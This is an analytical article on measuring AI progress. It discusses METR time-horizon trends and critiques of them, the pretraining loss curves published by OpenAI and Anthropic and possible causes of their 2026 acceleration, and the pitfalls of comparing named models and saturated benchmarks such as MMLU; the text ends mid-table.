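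According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But Faisal writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" in designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

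Models' judgment could be improving as fast as their performance on checkable work but lagging behind it, or it could be improving more slowly. Developers have a reason to expect slower improvement, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to choices such as a research direction, whose value may not be clear for months. But METR has only a few judgment tasks, and a rise from one grade to the next on them can't be converted into a doubling time.

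Earlier results suggest that the lag is constant. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software and found similar exponential trends, though the time horizons differed greatly between domains.

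Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic to support such conclusions. It also argues that the benchmarks from other fields share METR's weaknesses, since many of their human completion times are guesses and developers train heavily for all of them. This is a good reason not to count each field as independent confirmation. The benchmarks also consist mainly of work with checkable answers, so agreement among them provides little evidence about models' judgment.

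Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that models can complete much longer tasks on benchmarks than in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam (2026) compares horizons on tasks that the companies' employees gave to AI with the horizons he would expect from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the expected horizons are 33 times the real horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Faisal gives the real horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

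Some of that gap may come from the choice of an 80% threshold. Suppose GPT-5 faced a set of tasks in which 15% were impossible, for example because a file was missing. To succeed on 80% of the whole set, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks. Based on the curve above, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to less than five. Its 50% horizon would fall by a much smaller proportion, from 137 minutes to about 88. A ratio of 33 at 80% success can therefore greatly overstate the difference in what a model can do.

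Naam's comparison of growth rates is harder to explain this way. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would suggest. A constant share of impossible tasks would lower every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the growth rate unchanged. Employees may have started giving the models harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. The record is also short, covering only four months at one or two companies. Still, the slower growth is a reason to apply the 3.6-month figure only to well-specified work with checkable results.

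### Can the human times bear the weight?

Kwa and colleagues collected 558 attempts by people METR paid to do the tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and only 286 succeeded. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of those tasks, says that people had an incentive to drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that most attempts effectively ended at eight hours. Because METR averages only the times of successful attempts, a task that most people fail can look short if a few experts finish it quickly.

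*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to see how much such problems matter. METR treats each human time as exact, but the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in each one through to the final results. This made the intervals around model horizons 14% wider. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

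Doubling times are more robust to errors in the human task times than the horizons themselves are. If every human time is too long by a factor k, a model's horizon h becomes kh. Since log₂(kh) = log₂ k + log₂ h, the whole trend line moves up by log₂ k and its slope stays the same. A claim that GPT-6 Astra can do a week's work could therefore be badly wrong even if the doubling time is right.

Only an error that changes with task length can alter the slope. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If METR did so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and true progress would be faster than the chart suggests. For instance, if recorded time rose only as the 0.9 power of true time, a measured doubling time of four months would really be 3.6 months.

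The doubling time also depends on the success rate that defines the horizon. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest task on which a model is more reliable than a person. This measure doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The difference comes largely from the geometry of the two curves. Suppose the model's curve has steepness βₘ, the human curve has a lower steepness βₕ, and neither changes over time. The point where the curves cross then moves βₘ/(βₘ − βₕ) times as fast on a logarithmic scale as the model's horizon. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's, the crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast, which would account for the whole difference. The faster figure is a legitimate way to estimate when models will overtake people, but it is not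 evidence that models' abilities are growing faster than METR thinks.

### Do longer tasks just need more knowledge?

In METR's set of tasks, length is confounded with subject and expertise. The three-second task requires recognising the ending of a file name, while the eight-hour task requires knowing how to program graphics chips. A longer horizon could therefore mean that models have learned more subjects, without getting much better at keeping a long project on track.

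A related objection, made in *How to game the METR plot*, is that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of frontier horizons in 2025. Since the topics of these tasks were public, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics, even without intending to.

METR answers the first objection partly by definition. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work, and a lack of knowledge is part of what makes a task difficult. METR also doesn't count a long list of small jobs as a long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Kwa and colleagues found that models had improved mainly in reliability, recovery from mistakes, reasoning and use of tools. These improvements should help on any long project, but they don't show that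 a model could manage one lasting months.

According to a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, current measurements are noisy and easy to game, but the case for exponential growth is also based on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data. Training on a handful of topics could raise one model's score, but such training would have to become steadily more effective with each release to produce a trend.

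The post also argues that the S-curve makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale almost inevitable. With this curve, each additional success does raise the horizon by a roughly constant percentage. But the curve doesn't determine how many months pass before a model achieves that success, so it can't by itself produce a constant doubling time.

### Is the doubling time still shrinking?

A steady doubling every 3.6 months is ordinary exponential growth, and the growth rate rises only if the doubling time shrinks. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those figures use METR's old tasks and cover short periods, but like the later revisions, they indicate that growth sped up.

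The speed-up also made forecasts based on the older trend too low. In January 2026, Cotra estimated that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she considered this much too conservative. In November, METR measured a horizon of about a working week, which is near the top of her January range, though it used different tasks.

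A single speed-up followed by steady doubling fits these results well. The doubling time was about 3.7 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and METR's estimate was 3.6 months a year later. METR had earlier found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, in which the doubling time shrinks to zero by a fixed date. But that comparison ended in March 2025, before most of the faster growth, and Epoch AI's later curve fits don't rule out milder forms of continuing acceleration.

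A secondary measure, the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning, has grown faster than expected. A forecast based on models up to April 2026 said this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that GPT-6 Astra's is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes. The exact figure is uncertain because the model is also close to saturating these tasks, but even 8 minutes, the bottom of the wider range, is ahead of the forecast.

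Reinforcement learning may explain why the main trend sped up, and it could make the speed-up temporary. While RL uses only a small part of a developer's compute, the developer can increase that part much faster than the total. Once RL takes a large share, its compute can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted on these grounds that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

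## Prediction error of base models, as published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Benchmark indices and time horizons become unreliable once models can do nearly all the tasks. Pretraining loss keeps falling until it reaches the limit set by the text's unpredictability, so a developer can compare many generations on one text. Companies rarely publish their loss figures. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki released them for 13 OpenAI models, hoping that developers would agree on safety limits tied partly to loss. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little for almost three years after GPT-4, then fell steeply in 2026.

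### What a fixed text can measure

The figures describe base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Pachocki treats their loss on held-out text as a measure of compression, because an efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. A million tokens would compress to roughly 180 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99, and to about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

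The test text comes from OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model of that name, quotes a talk in which OpenAI's developers explained that they know this code isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it. They still considered it their best held-out text.

But the average gives every token the same weight. Suppose one token in a hundred is a decision, such as which algorithm to use, and the other 99 are easy to predict. A model that raises its probability for the right decision from 10% to 50% lowers its average loss by (ln 5)/100, or 0.016. Another model could get the same reduction by raising its probability for the easy tokens from 95% to 96.6%, without making better decisions.

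Loss also depends on how closely the training data resemble the test text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) compared training recipes from different years. Because the training data varied too, they used scores on ten benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text.

Loss on a fixed text also does not measure any gain from reasoning in writing, because the model has to predict each token without first writing out its reasoning. A reasoning model can therefore solve much harder problems than its predecessor even if its base model predicts text no better.

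### OpenAI's curve

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses that Pachocki gives. The table adds the equivalent perplexities.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet seen |

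*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in prediction error. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, was an exception, with a loss close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped considerably by GPT-6.2. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a still lower loss.

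METR fitted two connected straight lines to these data, leaving out the unreleased model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

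The ratio varies so much because the earlier slope is close to zero. Here is the 2026 pace compared with several steps between named models, using March 2022 as the date for GPT-3.5, as Epoch AI does.

| Step | Months | Fall in loss | Fall per year | 2026 pace compared with this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 2 times |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 | 35 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 4 times |
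| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 9 times |
| GPT-4 to o3 | 25 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 41 times |

The last ratio is almost meaningless because GPT-4's loss of 0.91 is rounded. The true value could be anywhere from 0.905 to 0.915, which would put the ratio between about 25 and 108. The first ratio is also unreliable because it depends on the date chosen for GPT-3.5. If we use the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the loss fell by 0.08 in three and a half months, which is faster than the 2026 pace.

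Several points in the flat period may also come from the same pretraining run. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, which suggests that OpenAI built all three on the same base model or very similar ones. If they share one, a fit that counts them separately gives that base model extra weight and includes its loss as late as April 2025, when o3 was released.

Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.041 a year, which is half the rate of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Even if the unreleased model has reached 0.70, the average is only 0.057 a year. The change of slope in 2026 is large in all of these comparisons except those with GPT-3.5, but much of it could be OpenAI catching up after a period of slower progress.

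Equal falls in loss are also not always equal advances. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor as a problem with the measure. The table shows what share of the reducible loss each fall removes under three assumed floors.

| Assumed floor | 0.99 to 0.91 | 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.69 |
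|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 58% | 64% |

If the floor is near zero, the next fall of 0.07 would remove only a small part of the error above it and require less than a doubling of effective compute. If the floor is at 0.65, the same fall would remove nearly two thirds of the error above it and require about a 300-fold increase. Both compute estimates use the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla fit, which is only a rough guide because it comes from different text.

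### Why the loss began to fall faster

At least five explanations are available, and they differ in what they predict for the next few models.

| Explanation | What happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | AI agents helped researchers find better methods | The loss keeps falling fast, at other companies too |
| A backlog of human research | OpenAI applied two years of findings at once | One large drop, then a slower fall |
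| Recovery from failed scale-ups | OpenAI fixed problems that had spoiled larger runs | A return to the earlier path, then a slower fall |
| Larger runs | OpenAI spent much more compute on pretraining | A fast fall for as long as that compute keeps growing fast |
| The test text | Newer models trained on more code, or the way OpenAI measures loss changed | A much smaller fall on other kinds of text |

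gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, combines the middle three. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during the two years before, which gw regards as common knowledge. Once it had solved those problems, it could put its unused findings and its much larger supply of computers to work. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 and that the largest training runs take three or four, so OpenAI had time for one or more further increases in scale. gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly right, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

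OpenAI's choices in 2025 are also consistent with a delay. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training, the stage that includes RL. Post-training a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too long or used too much of the compute needed for experiments. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again. A company that improves its models mainly through RL for two years will have a flat loss curve even if its researchers keep finding better pretraining methods.

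This doesn't rule out help from AI. Agents could have helped OpenAI's staff find the faults in failed runs or test the backlog of ideas, and a loss curve doesn't show who had the ideas. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, with AI itself contributing. But we can't infer from that forecast how much AI contributed to the current wave.

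Anthropic's data are the best available check on explanations specific to OpenAI. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. In an update to its analysis, METR finds that the decline in Anthropic's loss also seems to have sped up in 2026, but less clearly than the decline in OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat.

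Anthropic had no long plateau, which is good evidence that OpenAI's plateau had causes specific to OpenAI, and therefore that recovery from it explains part of the sevenfold ratio. That recovery can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster, but larger runs, AI-assisted research or some other shared cause might. Each company measures loss on its own text, however, so a fall of 0.1 at one is not equivalent to a fall of 0.1 at the other.

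Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Developers have recently concentrated on code, and OpenAI tests on code, so the fall in prediction error could reflect a narrower improvement than it seems to. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Test text that resembles what newer models train on would bias comparisons in their favour, whereas unusually difficult text would raise every model's loss and the effect would mostly cancel out.

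The change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also have affected the measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use cl100k, and GPT-4o uses o200k. If o200k cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model with the same total error would have a loss of 0.96 per token instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the loss after GPT-4 would look flatter than it should, and the ratio between the two slopes would be too high. The change couldn't have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

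The next models should help to choose among these explanations. If the loss is 0.76 in November 2026 and keeps falling by 0.156 a year, it will reach 0.70 about five months later and 0.68 about six months later. At the average pace since GPT-4, the same falls would take one and a half to two years.

### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool. His main objection to relying on it alone is that it doesn't measure what RL adds, and he cites OpenAI's own models as evidence. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists those models' losses beside their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

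| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

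These comparisons are strong evidence that large improvements can occur without better pretraining. They are less suitable for measuring the effect of RL alone, because o1 and o3 also use far more inference compute than GPT-4o. Without their written reasoning, the two models would lose some of the 22 points.

In the same data, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher, though both answer without a long chain of reasoning. This is what we would expect if better pretraining makes models more capable, but other differences in their training may have contributed.

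The gain in ability from a given fall in loss is unlikely to be constant, though. METR's line for 2026 falls by about 0.12 between February and November. If every fall of 0.028 added ten points, as between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, that decline alone would add about 42. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by only about 24 points from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and that rise includes the effect of further RL. The AECI and Epoch AI's index are not interchangeable, but the gap is large enough to make a constant gain implausible.

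Loss can also make a capable model look weak. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. This case is easy to recognize, but harder ones could arise if a developer trained models to predict several tokens at once, or used data that made ordinary prediction worse in ways that were difficult to undo.

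### Why the capability indices did not bend with the loss

Capability and OpenAI's loss began improving faster at different times. The frontier on Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The loss began falling faster in early 2026, but according to METR, neither Epoch's index nor METR's own, the MCI, shows a break in trend at that time. This mismatch needs an explanation because METR expects loss to be at least partly related to intelligence.

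In a research note dated 5 December 2026, which had less review than METR's reports, three METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well the base model predicts and in how effectively the trained model uses additional output tokens. The benchmarks behind both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so using them more effectively can raise scores even when the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two abilities has shifted over time at OpenAI.

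In an invented example, ability could have risen by 14 points in 2025, with 12 from better use of output tokens and 2 from better prediction. It could have risen by another 14 in 2026, with 4 from better use of tokens and 10 from better prediction. The loss would then have fallen much faster in 2026, while the index rose at the same rate as before.

The hypothesis therefore requires one source of progress to slow as the other speeds up. That could happen if OpenAI moved compute and researchers from RL to pretraining, but otherwise it would be a coincidence.

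Results from tests that allow no written reasoning give some independent support to METR's proposal. These tests remove most of the benefit of output tokens, so a sudden improvement in base models should be easier to see on them. GPT-6 Astra did far better on such tests than forecast, as expected if METR's explanation is right, though the estimates are rough.

The indices may also have missed a modest acceleration, because they include only nine months of data after the break in loss. The unusually high scores of November 2026 could still turn out to reflect a faster pace.

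A frontier index also combines companies whose progress sped up at different times. nostalgebraist separates the scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. If the leading company keeps changing, the index may not show a change in one company's pace when it happens.

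Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it possible to estimate how much ability rises when loss is held fixed. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models released from January 2025 to July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured their base models' losses on text newer than any of their training data, adjusted for differences in tokenizers, and fitted

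ECI score = a − b · loss + c · release date.

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year, so models improved at fixed loss about 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

About half of the progress in these models therefore came with lower loss. The other half includes everything else that improved over time, such as RL, better use of inference compute and data aimed at particular skills, which the calculation can't separate. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, which makes it harder to separate the effect of loss from that of date.

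Ivanov's result is also relevant to Ord's concern about code. When he repeated the calculation with web text, code and a mixture of other material, the losses on the three were strongly correlated and his main estimate hardly changed. This makes it less likely that testing on code badly distorts comparisons in general, but he didn't test OpenAI's private codebase or the models that produced its 2026 break. Ivanov is also unsure whether the 52% figure applies to closed frontier models. From GPT-4o to o3, nearly all of OpenAI's improvement occurred at fixed loss.

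### Do new abilities arrive at particular losses?

Pachocki's list of losses and abilities could be read as evidence of qualitative change. If groundbreaking mathematics becomes possible at a loss of 0.76 and something equally new at 0.68 to 0.70, a gradual fall in loss leads to distinct stages, and developers could anticipate the next one. Du and colleagues found some experimental support for the general idea, in that models scored at chance on four tests until they reached a particular loss, whatever their size.

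Small differences in loss can have large effects on long answers. If one wrong token spoils an answer, a 0.15 fall in loss makes a 20-token answer about 20 times as likely to be right, and a 100-token answer more than three million times as likely. These ratios are the same whatever the floor. A useful ability could therefore appear over a narrow range of losses without any jump in the loss.

However, OpenAI's data don't establish that 0.76 is such a threshold. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 is far better at mathematics, so a given loss can't be enough for mathematical ability. The loss required may also depend on how much RL and inference compute a developer adds, and OpenAI had two more years to improve its methods for RL and inference before it had a model at 0.76.

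To isolate the effect of pretraining, OpenAI would have to take base models at losses of, say, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, give each the same RL and inference compute, and test them on problems that allow partial credit. A sharp change in the scores near 0.76 would support the existence of a threshold. Steady improvement would suggest that the models had gradually become good enough for people to notice.

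The list also matches abilities to losses after the fact. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses. With only a few loss levels and many abilities to choose from, it is easy to find an impressive ability that appeared near each level. Like Du and colleagues' threshold, the 0.76 figure applies only to one developer's models and text.

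Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 differs because he made it before the results. But his phrase "further transformative capabilities" could describe almost any strong model released in 2027. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a transformative ability could arrive without a further fall in loss. The forecast would be a real test of thresholds if Pachocki named in advance the tasks and the scores he expects above and below that range.

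## Comparing a named model with its predecessor

Most people judge AI progress by trying a new model and comparing it with the last one they used, rather than by following capability indices or loss curves. Companies encourage this by giving their models version numbers. Such comparisons can be informative, but the results depend on the choice of models, settings and tests.

### From preschooler to PhD

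The most popular comparison likens successive models to a growing child. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2, which could barely count to five, to a preschooler, and GPT-3, which could correct grammar and write simple marketing copy, to an elementary-school student. He called GPT-4 a smart high-schooler because it scored better than most high-school students on their own exams. He argued that another jump of the same size by the end of 2027 could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job.

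The forecast assumed that similar multiplications of compute would keep producing similar amounts of growing up. Aschenbrenner took his compute figures from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Increase | School stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | | Preschool |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 75-fold | Elementary school |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 27- to 133-fold | High school |

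He estimated that effective compute, which includes gains from better methods, had grown between 30,000-fold and a millionfold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His best guess for the next four years was another 100,000-fold. He separately counted the gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as letting a model reason in writing or use tools.

Aschenbrenner called the comparison with human intelligence "difficult and flawed". A child's abilities develop more or less together, so a teacher can infer a lot about what else a child can do from the child's school grade. GPT-4 could pass the exams, but it had no long-term memory and, by his estimate, could only think usefully about a problem for the equivalent of a few minutes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists GPT-4's equivalence to a bright high-schooler as the first leap of faith in his argument, because the rest builds on it.

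School grades are also a poor measure of progress. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert (Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*). The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 covers about four years of schooling in Altman's comparison and about eight in Aschenbrenner's. Even if everyone agreed on the grades, they would not show acceleration, since Aschenbrenner described a child growing up at a constant three times the normal speed.

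### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole version number, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A tenfold increase is half of such a step on a logarithmic scale. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, fitted the pattern because it used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) quotes this figure from the notes of Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had early access to the model.

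Karpathy found everything about GPT-4.5 "a little bit better", though not in ways that were easy to identify. In his informal poll on pairs of answers, people preferred the older GPT-4o in four of five rounds. Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that the model already lagged its competitors. OpenAI described it as "not a frontier model" in a safety document quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet*. OpenAI later removed the sentence, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5*.

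The results in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) help explain the reception. o3-mini is a small reasoning model that OpenAI released four weeks before GPT‑4.5.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

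GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all of these tests. It answered far more factual questions correctly than o3-mini but was much worse at mathematics and programming. It also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. Many customers therefore had little reason to use it.

GPT-4.5 did better as a test of scaling. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates the effect of pretraining compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and presumably trained with much the same methods. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as this estimate predicts for a tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4. The extra compute had worked about as expected, but reasoning training had become a cheaper way to improve the skills customers were paying for.

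With GPT-5, version numbers stopped tracking training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to follow the old pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, new reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, developers could match a model that had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

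These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on all research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. Its smaller training run is not evidence that OpenAI could have improved its models without more compute.

GPT-5 got mixed reviews in its first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025). Users complained about its cold tone and posted examples of its simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. One reason for the mixed reviews, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), is that GPT-5 was a collection of models, some that reasoned at length and one that answered very quickly, so two people who tried it on the same day may have tested different models.

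### Five rates from one set of scores

The ECI puts all these models on one scale, but it doesn't determine which two to compare. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Earlier model | Later model | Difference | Months between | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (126.2) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 23.8 | 29 | 10 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 (147.5) | GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | 2.5 | 2 | 16 |
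| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (158.7) | 8.7 | 8.5 | 12 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 11.7 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 (150.3) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 11.4 | 6.5 | 21 |

Someone could choose the first and last rows and claim that progress had doubled in speed, or choose the second and third and claim that it had slowed.

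The first row's average of 10 points a year combines two very different periods. OpenAI gained about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and about 17 a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The 2.5-point gain in the second row shows how small one step can be when releases are frequent. It is too small to be sure of, since o3-pro's 90% interval runs from 146.0 to 151.3. Someone who had last used GPT-4 would have seen a gain of almost 24 points. The typical record-holder since GPT-4 has led the ECI for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress comes to about 2 points.

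The last three rows differ mainly in how they treat the Pro versions, which use more inference compute on each answer. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 Pro counts that extra compute as progress. Comparing GPT-5 Pro with GPT-5.5 Pro avoids this, but the result depends on which release date we use for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI uses October 2025, when OpenAI opened the model to developers, but ChatGPT subscribers could already use it in August. If we count from August, the rate falls from 21 points a year to 16.

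A single version number can cover an even wider range of scores. GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version from May 2026, scores 143.6, which is 15 points below GPT-5.5 and 6 below GPT-5 from the previous summer. A user who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Instant could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's models were getting worse.

The measured rate also depends on which version of GPT-4 is the starting point. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the updated version scores only 121.9. Measured from there, progress to GPT-5 was 13 points a year instead of 10. The two versions' intervals overlap, so the update may not have been weaker than the original.

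People also like to compare record-setting models, which exaggerates progress because some set records partly through luck. GPT-5.5's 90% interval is 5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 1.5. If four new models were exactly as able as one old model, and their scores had independent errors of that size, the best of the four would still score about 1.5 points above the old model on average.

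Both models' scores should also come from the same version of the index, because Epoch AI keeps revising them. Claude Fable 5's score was 161 in June 2026, according to the news site ProPakistani, and had risen to 162.5 by September.

### When a test has no room left

MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, illustrates a further problem with comparing models on a single test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the scores of OpenAI's models on it. The last column adds the ECI for models in Epoch AI's September data.

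| Model | MMLU score | Gain over the model above | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 32.4% | | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 11.5 | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 42.5 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7% | 2.3 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 90.2% | 1.5 | 137.5 |

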